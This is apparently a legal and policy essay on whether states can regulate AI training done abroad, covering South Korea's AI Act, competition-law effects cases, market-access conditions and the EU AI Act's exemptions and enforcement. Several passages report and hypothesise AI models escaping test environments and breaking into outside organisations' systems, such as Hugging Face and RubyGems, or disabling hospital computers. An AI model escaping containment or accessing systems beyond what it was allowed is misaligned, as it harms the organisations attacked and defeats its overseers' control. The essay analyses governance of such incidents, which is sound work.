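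The Act has special safety duties for the largest systems. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the science ministry's notice on the implementing decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Companies whose systems exceed it may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life cycle, and report the results to the ministry. "Life cycle" could include training, but an unreleased model in B has no Korean users to protect.

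A foreign AI company without an address in Korea may also have to appoint a local representative. The US government's International Trade Administration lists the conditions, any one of which is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year
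- an earlier fine for ignoring an order from the ministry

The representative gives officials someone in Korea to deal with, and Chambers notes that the law treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The penalties are small. Under the Act's rules for AI in sensitive uses such as health care, a company can be fined only after it ignores a corrective order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). The ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and said before the Act took effect that it would hold off on fines for at least a year, so the law's first year is a poor test of whether it can change what a foreign developer does.

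### An escape during testing

The European Commission took up the issue of escaped models in 2026 in connection with the EU AI Act. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model in state B when it escapes its test environment and disables hospital computers in state C. C has a fairly strong claim to apply its rules to the developer. The damage is substantial, and it is direct because nobody made a separate decision to attack the hospital.

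The developer did not intend the attack, which would be a serious problem for C under *Alcoa* and *Hartford Fire*. But the 1982 statute and the EU test refer only to foreseeable effects, and C could point to earlier escapes or to warnings from the developer's own staff. C could also cite the Lotus case, in which Turkey was free to prosecute even though nobody had meant to sink its ship.

The competition cases are only analogies, but the doubt about applying the doctrine outside economic law should matter less for physical damage, which resembles the textbook example of someone firing a gun across a border. The wording of Korea's Act fits this case badly because the hospital was not a user of the model in the ordinary sense. Korea would therefore have to argue that the attack affected its market.

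### Misuse after release

Now suppose the developer releases the model and a criminal in C uses it to attack the same hospital. C can prosecute the criminal without relying on the effects doctrine. To regulate the developer as well, C would have to show that the harm was a direct effect of what the developer did. The developer would argue that the criminal's choice to attack broke the chain of causation. C's reply would be stronger if the developer had released the model despite tests showing that it could plan such attacks.

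C has a simpler argument if the developer sells the model in C, because under *Wood Pulp* selling in a territory is conduct in that territory. C's argument is weaker if the criminal downloaded open weights from a foreign website, or used an app that a company in another country had built on the model. *Intel* gives C some support, since Intel's chips went to a Chinese company first and would have reached Europe only inside that company's notebooks. But Intel had a deliberate strategy to shut out AMD, and most developers have no comparable plan involving C.

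C would also have to connect the harm to the training. If testing during training would have revealed the danger, and the developer could have removed it then, the failure to test contributed to the attack. If someone removed the safeguards after release, C has better grounds for regulating the release than the training run.

### A risky run that has harmed nobody

The hardest case is a training run in B that could produce a very dangerous model but has so far harmed nobody. It also matters most for a law requiring tests during training, because the tests are meant to find problems before they cause harm. *Hartford Fire* referred to an effect that foreign conduct "did in fact produce", and Hand assumed in *Alcoa* that intention without effect was not enough. Here there has been no effect in C, and there is no intention to cause one unless the developer wants to harm C.

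*Gencor* is the best precedent for C. The Commission banned the merger before it happened, so nobody in Europe had yet paid more for platinum. Gencor objected that the Commission was claiming jurisdiction over "future and hypothetical behaviour", since the merged company and its rival might never abuse their position. According to Ryngaert's summary, the court answered that the main purpose of merger control was to stop companies from acquiring a position they could abuse. The change in the market therefore counted as the effect, whether or not any abuse followed.

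C could make the same argument about weights. Once a run has produced a model that can disable hospitals, and the developer has neither tested it properly nor secured it against theft, people in C are less safe than before. C may have to spend money on defences immediately, even though any attack is still hypothetical. The rule would also be useless if C had to wait for harm, because C cannot undo a catastrophe or recall stolen weights.

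Suppose the training run has a one in a thousand chance of causing €100 billion of damage in C. The expected loss is €100 million, the same as from a cartel that is certain to overcharge C's consumers by that amount. If C's government may act against the cartel, it has a reasonable argument for acting against the training run too.

One reply is that nobody can estimate the one in a thousand chance of catastrophe with much confidence. The Commission could study platinum sales and the number of suppliers, while forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on far less data and experts disagree widely about them. The judges in *Intel* accepted probable effects in place of proven ones, but that does not fully solve the problem, because a one in a thousand chance is not probable in the ordinary sense, however bad the outcome would be.

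The argument also gives too many countries the same claim. A dangerous model might threaten nearly everyone, so Brazil, Kenya and almost every other state could regulate the same training run in B. Gencor and Lonrho had large sales in the Community, so it had a closer connection to their merger than most of the world did. A foreign arms factory also makes other countries less safe, but governments normally respond with diplomacy and defence rather than by claiming authority over the factory.

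C could respond to these objections by regulating only training runs above a high computing threshold, where there is specific evidence of danger, such as the developer's own tests of an earlier version, and the possible harm in C is severe. That argument would be respectable but untested under the European approach, and much harder to win under the American cases. C might do better to rely on protection of the state, the ground on which governments punish the counterfeiting of their currency abroad even if none of the fake notes has reached them. But that ground has mostly covered deliberate acts against a state, and a careless developer is not trying to harm C.

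Even a narrow rule would depend on information that C may not have. The Commission knew about the platinum merger because Gencor and Lonrho had to report it, and their large platinum sales in Europe gave them good reason to comply. A developer with no business in C has no such reason to report a training run.

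## Can a state make safe training a condition of selling there?

A developer that wants customers in C has a reason to report its training runs if C will not let it sell there otherwise. Such a rule is a market-access condition, a requirement that a company must meet before it may offer a product in a country, wherever it made the product. The requirement can concern the product itself, such as the strength of a car's brakes, or the way the company made it. C's officials can enforce either kind by stopping sales in C, without giving orders in B.

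Governments have regulated foreign production like this for decades. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that a country may sometimes make imports depend on how foreigners fish, but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it expected other countries to copy the American programme. The United States then made the rule more flexible, and the WTO upheld it in 2001 after Malaysia challenged it again.

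In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about airlines. It upheld a rule that, from 2012, required any airline using an EU airport to hand over carbon allowances for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part over the Atlantic or the United States. American airlines had argued that the EU was regulating foreign airspace. The Court held that the rule applied only to aircraft that came to an EU airport, and that the EU could set conditions for coming there. An AI developer also chooses whether to enter C's market, so C could defend tests during training in the same way. But the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights within a year of its start, after protests from China, India, the United States and others.

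### Who has to obey the AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies the same idea to AI. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 2(1), the rules bind any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider or its data centre is located.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of how a company might do this, which include remote access, a download, a website chatbot and a phone app. The guidelines also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases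 its enforcement on them.

A developer can opt out of a provider's duties in the EU by clearly ruling out use of its model there. Suppose a developer sells access only in America, and an American customer builds an app on the model and offers the app in Europe. The developer still counts as the provider unless it has ruled out EU use, in which case the customer takes over the provider's duties. The app may then stay out of Europe, because the customer had no part in the training and would struggle to show that it was safe.

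The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, which costs tens of millions of euros according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and must follow the rules while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as evidence, because a model with good safeguards still counts as risky. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

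Developers calculate the total computing themselves. They must include the computing used to generate private training data, even data they later threw away, but not the computing used for failed experiments or for training a larger model from which a smaller one learned. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

Ansari (2026) objects in *Beyond Training* that thresholds like this ignore the computing a model uses when it runs. An ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. This loophole matters more for developers just behind the frontier than for frontier developers, whose largest training runs are far above 10^25 FLOP anyway.

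### Which duties concern the training

The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. Small experiments before that run do not count. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. The table lists the main duties, drawing on the guidelines and the Commission's *General FAQ*.

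| Duty | Who has it | Link to the training |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | Providers of systemic-risk models | Can fall due before the run starts |
| Keep technical documentation (Article 53) | All providers, with an exception for open-source models | Describes training, testing, data, computing and energy use |
| Inform companies that build on the model (Article 53) | As above | Describes the data |
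| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Article 53) | All providers | Concerns the data, not safety |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54) | Providers outside the EU, with the same exception | None |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it (Article 55) | Providers of systemic-risk models | Can take place during training |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | As above | Covers risks that stem from development |
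| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | As above | Covers theft or escape of the weights |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55) | As above | Covers security where appropriate throughout the model's life |

The exception for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Through notification, the EU learns that a training run exists, which C did not know in the earlier examples. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run and to notify then if the estimate is high enough. The EU could therefore learn of a run in Texas or Abu Dhabi before it begins. The notification only has to give the amount of computing, to two significant figures, and explain the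 estimate.

Article 55 comes closest to the law that C wanted, but the provider evaluates its own model, and the Act sets no dates for tests during the run. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, fills some of the gap. It asks developers to run lighter tests at set points in a model's development, which they may define by the amount of training done. In most cases, it also asks them to bring in outside evaluators before release. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. A company that has not signed must show that it complies in some other way and can expect more questions.

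These duties depend on a later sale in the EU, and lawyers dispute how far they bind a developer before that sale. But a developer that hopes to sell there cannot put off the work, because after training ends it can test a half-trained model only if it kept copies.

The representative, like the one in Korea's law, gives officials someone local to deal with. Article 54 requires the representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years, answer the authorities' questions, and, if the developer breaks the rules, resign and tell the authorities why. But the developer does not have to keep any money in the EU.

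### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not compel anyone to comply until 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The powers over general-purpose models took effect on time.

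The AI Office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and the provider must give them access, including to source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For open weights, these orders would only stop new downloads. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies the same maximum to refusing documents or access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million.

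Nothing in this chapter lets officials enter a data centre, even one in the EU, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, lets the Commission search premises. For AI models, the Commission has to rely on remote access and paperwork, which the provider can supply from anywhere. This avoids most of the problem of acting on foreign soil, because the provider grants the access itself to stay in the market, but it also means the Office sees roughly what the provider shows it.

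### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI models its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the EU wanted to know how developers keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said some developers got no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission. A company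 that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the strongest measure: "We can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Virkkunen confirmed requests that, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), concerned two summer incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

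By early December the Office had apparently fined nobody and taken no model off the market, but after four months that is not much evidence of weakness. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against X and other platforms soon after the Digital Services Act began to apply to them, but issued no fines in the first year.

Staffing is a more serious worry. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and five members of the European Parliament had already warned that it had too few resources for its tasks. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. The Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and on outside testing firms, but it is supposed to check the work of companies that employ thousands and can pay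 evaluators far more.

The clearest result so far came before the AI Office had its powers. The Commission spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had raised alarm. Regnier warned that once the Office had its powers in August, the Commission would make sure to get access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic agreed in June, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. The approaching deadline may have helped, but Anthropic was also under public pressure, and OpenAI had already offered access to one of its own models. Either way, the Commission was asking for a finished model, not one in training.

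### Chinese audit papers

Two American precedents show that a state can secure inspections abroad by making them a condition of market access. In the first, a 2002 law required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to let the inspectors see full audit papers, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese companies still raised money in New York during that time.

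Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. It required the market regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put more than 200 companies at risk of a trading ban.

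China's regulators signed an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They chose the audits themselves, saw the papers without deletions and interviewed the staff. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

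The threat was credible because it had a deadline and Congress had left officials little choice about carrying it out. It also applied to companies that China wanted to keep in New York. But the United States still needed China's consent, and the threat only gave China a reason to grant it. Some companies left instead. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

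### Foreign drug plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long inspected foreign factories. A foreign plant that makes medicines for Americans must register with the agency and follow its manufacturing rules. If a drug appears to come from a plant that breaks those rules, the FDA can turn it away at the border without showing that the drug itself is faulty. In 2012 Congress added that a drug counts as adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so the FDA can also turn away drugs from plants that keep inspectors out.

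In 2008 the FDA blocked more than 30 generic drugs from two Indian plants belonging to Ranbaxy, then one of the largest generic manufacturers. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements, and paid $500 million. Much of the case came from a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, who had told the authorities that the company was inventing test data, which inspectors alone might have missed. The AI Office will probably need whistleblowers at least as much as the FDA did, and it has opened a channel for them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

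The drug inspections have known weaknesses. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that the FDA often gave foreign plants up to twelve weeks' notice, and that inspectors sometimes relied on translators supplied by the plant. The threat of an import ban is also weaker when the country depends on the supplier. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had let in more than 150 drugs or ingredients from factories under import bans, mostly to avoid shortages.

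### What is different about AI

C could copy the 2012 drug rule almost word for word and treat a model as unsafe if its developer refused an inspection of the training. C would then not have to prove that anything had gone wrong in B. The rule would work less well for AI models than it does for drugs.

A drug plant makes the same pill every day, so an inspector who finds a fault can come back next month, but a frontier training run happens only once. C could borrow the auditors' approach and require developers to keep test results, logs and copies of the unfinished model for later inspection. Inspectors could use these records to check whether a developer had tested properly, but by then it would be too late to stop a dangerous run.

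Drug inspectors and auditors also work from standards their professions have refined for decades. The European Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first, and without an agreed test, a developer can dispute any failure.

Foreign inspections also carry a security risk, because the weights of a frontier model are worth stealing and each additional inspector makes theft slightly more likely. Inspecting a pill factory doesn't endanger patients in this way. The home state may cite the security risk in objecting to inspectors' access, as China did with the audit papers.

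Finally, the United States has the world's largest markets for stocks and medicines, and few companies can afford to lose either. C also needs the developer, because banning one of the handful of frontier models would take it away from C's own hospitals, banks and programmers. C might therefore make exceptions, as the FDA does for scarce drugs.

### The Brussels effect

The EU is large enough that companies often apply its rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect and set out five conditions for it in a 2012 article and a 2020 book:

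- the regulator has a large market
- it has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules
- it chooses strict rules
- the rules concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as capital
- companies find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for each market

The EU meets the first condition with about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and the third with the most demanding AI law of any large market. Its consumers also stay in the EU, so a developer cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters or its chips. It is doubtful that the EU meets the second condition with a unit of 36 people.

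The last condition is unusually favourable to rules about training, because a second frontier training run just for Europe would cost too much. If a developer tests a model properly to meet EU rules, its customers in Kenya and Brazil get the tested model too. Rules about the finished service lack this advantage, because a company can switch features on and off by country.

There is some early evidence of the effect. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with the Act. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data for the same reason. These measures take little effort, and neither makes training safer. Better safety testing would be harder to attribute to the EU, because several developers had published their own testing policies before the Act's duties began.

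### Certifying whole countries

A small country such as Kenya cannot expect foreign developers to change how they train AI in order to sell there. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposes a way for smaller countries to act together. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country's AI regulations met an agreed minimum and whether the country enforced them. Members would then refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI from those countries had been used at any stage of making the goods. They might also refuse to export chips to those countries.

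The model comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and leaves aircraft inspections to that government. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and many listed countries have changed their laws to get off it.

This arrangement would appeal to C because officials from A and B would do the inspecting. They can enter the data centre without anyone's permission, and they need not share the developer's secrets with C. Drug regulators already do something similar. Since 2019 the FDA has been able to rely on inspections by the authorities of every EU country instead of sending its own staff to each plant.

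The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can ask which country a shrimp came from, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether AI helped to design it, write its software or schedule its delivery. Certification by country also punishes careful developers for their government's failings. The WTO's judges criticised the original shrimp ban for this, because it kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat's country had no certificate. The members would also have to decide what to do about the United States and China. A ban on goods made with American AI would hurt most members far more than it hurt America, so the plan probably needs at least one of the two as a member.

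### Staying out of the market

The main objection to market-access conditions is that developers can simply stay away, leaving C with neither the product nor the safety. Companies have already kept several AI products out of the EU for a time:

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator |
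| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Compliance with local rules |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | "Unpredictable" European regulation |

Three of the four arrived within about five months. Meta's case is more worrying because its licence withheld the weights from EU developers with no end date, and Meta repeated the restriction for Llama 4 in 2025. None of the companies was mainly objecting to safety tests during training, so these cases show only that developers are willing to delay. Bertuzzi expects, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late because of the AI Act's rules.

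A delay of a few weeks doesn't necessarily mean the rule has failed. If the developer needs that time to finish its tests, the wait is one that the rule was always going to impose on Europeans. But if the developer only uses the time to fill in forms, Europeans gain nothing from the delay.

Whether a developer leaves for good depends on how much profit it makes in C. Suppose a developer makes €200 million a week worldwide, and C's tests would delay a new model by two weeks everywhere and cost the developer those two weeks' profit, or €400 million. If C provides 15% of its profit, or about €1.6 billion a year, the developer will comply. If C provides 1%, or about €100 million, it will leave. The break-even point is just under 4%. The figures are invented, but they show why a state needs a bigger market to enforce a rule about training than a rule about the finished service. A slower training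 run reduces the developer's profit worldwide, while a local filter costs it only a little in C.

C can improve these odds by asking for tests that do not slow the training run much, by accepting tests that A already requires, or by joining with other countries, as Trager and his co-authors suggest. Vague rules worsen the odds, because a developer that cannot work out the cost of complying in advance may stay away to be safe, which is roughly the reason Meta gave. The home state can also affect the developer's decision, for instance with tariffs like those President Trump threatened after the EU fined Google in July 2026.

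A developer can withdraw from the EU market only partially. It can sell last year's model there, with all the required paperwork, and keep its newest model for its own researchers or a few partners elsewhere. Europeans would hardly notice that the newest model was missing. But a condition on sales would not cover the most dangerous model, because it would not be sold in the EU.

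## Does the EU AI Act reach a model still being trained or tested abroad?

In the summer of 2026, models that two American companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The incidents forced the EU to decide whether its AI Act covers a model before anyone sells it in Europe.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were meant to have no internet access but exploited flaws in the test environment, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents, AI programs that act on their own, escaped OpenAI's controls and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident (Andrš, 2026, *You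 Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. This happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Faisal names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased Anthropic model. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test.

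The EU's connection to these events is through the victims. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny. The connection is less clear for the Anthropic incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches hit any organisation based in the EU.

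### The exemptions for research and testing

Three passages limit the Act's reach before a provider places a model on the EU market:

- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development on a model or system "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". In the version adopted in 2024, it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.
- **Article 2(6)** exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
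- **Recital 97**, a paragraph of the preamble, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

Judges use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

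OpenAI's best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts testing before a model is placed on the market, because it was testing its models when they escaped. The Commission could reply that an attack on a real company counts as testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption doesn't cover. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run to collect data, and an accident hardly fits that definition.

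The exemption also covers only models that are not yet on the market. If Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7 in the EU when that test took place, Article 2(8) would not cover the test. It might still cover the test of the unreleased model, even though much the same thing went wrong in both tests.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) is narrower than it looks. The Act does not define scientific research, so Apollo, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, borrows the definition in the EU's chemicals law, which covers controlled, laboratory-scale work not aimed at developing a product. Apollo's examples include models built to study the inner workings of neural networks and a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. Apollo concedes that the Commission could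 choose a broader definition that includes research on the scale of CERN's particle collider.

OpenAI calls the model that played the largest part in the break-in a research model, but the research exemption applies only if OpenAI both developed and used it solely for research. If the company's staff also used the model to build the next version of a commercial product, the exemption probably would not apply.

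### Four routes for internal use

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four ways to bring internal use within Article 2(1). All four concern AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface.

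The most convincing argument that the Act applies relies on the term "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer in San Francisco that lets its staff in Dublin work with an unreleased system fits that definition quite well. If only the staff in San Francisco use it, the argument fails because the use is outside the Union.

A weaker argument for applying the Act is that internal use counts as placing a system on the market, because the developer makes the system available for business use and its own business counts. Under EU product law, supply normally means a transaction between two parties. An American parent company that hands a system to its Irish subsidiary might qualify, but a company that gives a new tool to its own employees has not obviously supplied it to anyone.

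Pistillo also points out that the Act covers deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work there. A foreign developer with a European office could be one. The Act's text supports this reading, but applying it would achieve little, because deployers have few duties and most of those concern high-risk uses such as recruitment. Deployers do not have to assess systemic risks under Article 55.

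The last route has the longest reach. The Act covers a foreign company if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A system running in Texas can be covered if somebody in Paris uses a report it writes. A lawyer could argue that this includes code an internal system writes for a product sold in Europe. But the preamble refers to output intended for use in the EU, so it would be hard to include an attack that nobody at the company intended.

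Even if the argument about systems succeeds, it does not establish that Article 55 applies, because that article's duties fall on providers of models. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that put systems into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Apollo expects this to cover most internal use at frontier companies, since engineers need tools and permissions around a model to do much with it.

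This is a reasonable reading, but the same recital contains the exception for purely internal processes, so the argument depends heavily on the sentence about systemic risk. A developer would answer that no duties are "relevant" until a model reaches the market. It could add that Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. No court has ruled on any of this. A frontier model has a fair chance of being covered if European staff use it every day for commercial work, but probably isn't covered if only engineers in California use it.

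None of the four routes covers training itself. Apollo Research accepts that Article 2(8) exempts training done before a model is first deployed, whether internally or externally. Pistillo separately considers the duties on models that the Act does cover, because those duties also apply before release. A developer may therefore be accountable for how it trained a model that it sells in the EU, but may have no obligations for a model that it never deploys.

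### The Commission's answer

In September the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October an unnamed official was more cautious in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), saying, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face, the Act would become enforceable. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

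The two statements are compatible if developers have duties during training but the Commission waits for a release or an escape before enforcing them. Article 52 supports the idea of early duties, because its notification rule can require a developer to report a training run before it starts. That requirement would be odd if the Act did not apply until release.

The escape rule is harder to find in the Act's text. The official was in essence applying the effects doctrine, but Article 2 does not make effects in the EU a trigger for the rules on models. South Korea's AI law includes such a trigger. The EU Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition determines which models carry the strictest duties and does not bring an unreleased model within the law.

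Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to call an escape putting an agent into service. On the Act's wording, he has the better argument about an unreleased model. Putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to supply Hugging Face with the agent that broke into its systems.

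Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. Gori compared the problem to EU product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. If an AI model escaped, regulators might have to ask what the developer had done to prevent the escape, and not only whether the developer had intended it.

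The Commission may be preparing an argument along those lines. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the inadequate precautions, with the escape as evidence. This avoids the awkward claim that a runaway agent has entered service. The argument still requires a duty to assess risks during research, so the Commission would have a stronger case if the developer had released the model in the EU or later did so.

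An earlier incident suggests that the Commission already thinks such a duty exists. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time because its enforcement powers only began in August.

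OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated to some extent. Both told the Commission about the July incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), and both answered its formal requests for information in October. Commissioner Virkkunen had said that the AI Office's questions to developers covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Answering does not commit either company to the view that the Act applies. Both sell other models in the EU, so ignoring the AI Office would be risky even with a good legal argument that it does not.

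As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

A fine may be the only penalty that matters in these cases. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the order has little effect if nobody there can buy the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and was using another. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead require limits on internet access until the developer had fixed the safety problems. This would interfere with the developer's work much more directly than a sales ban, so a company would have more reason to challenge it in court.

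### A model that stays inside

Suppose the developer never offers its best model in the EU, the model never escapes, and only staff in the home state use it, for research. The Commission's escape rule does not apply, and Pistillo's routes mostly fail because no system or output is used in the EU. The developer would lose very little by arranging this, since it could keep its European sales and would only have to block its Dublin office from one internal model.

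Even models that later reach Europe can spend a long time in this position. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. A developer that uses its strongest models to build their successors might have good commercial reasons to wait longer or never sell them.

Anthropic's Mythos model shows how little the EU can do about a model that its developer keeps off the European market. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had identified thousands of software vulnerabilities, and limited access to selected organisations under its Project Glasswing programme. About 200 organisations eventually took part, including the US government. The Commission had an obvious interest in the model because Europeans use much the same software as everyone else.

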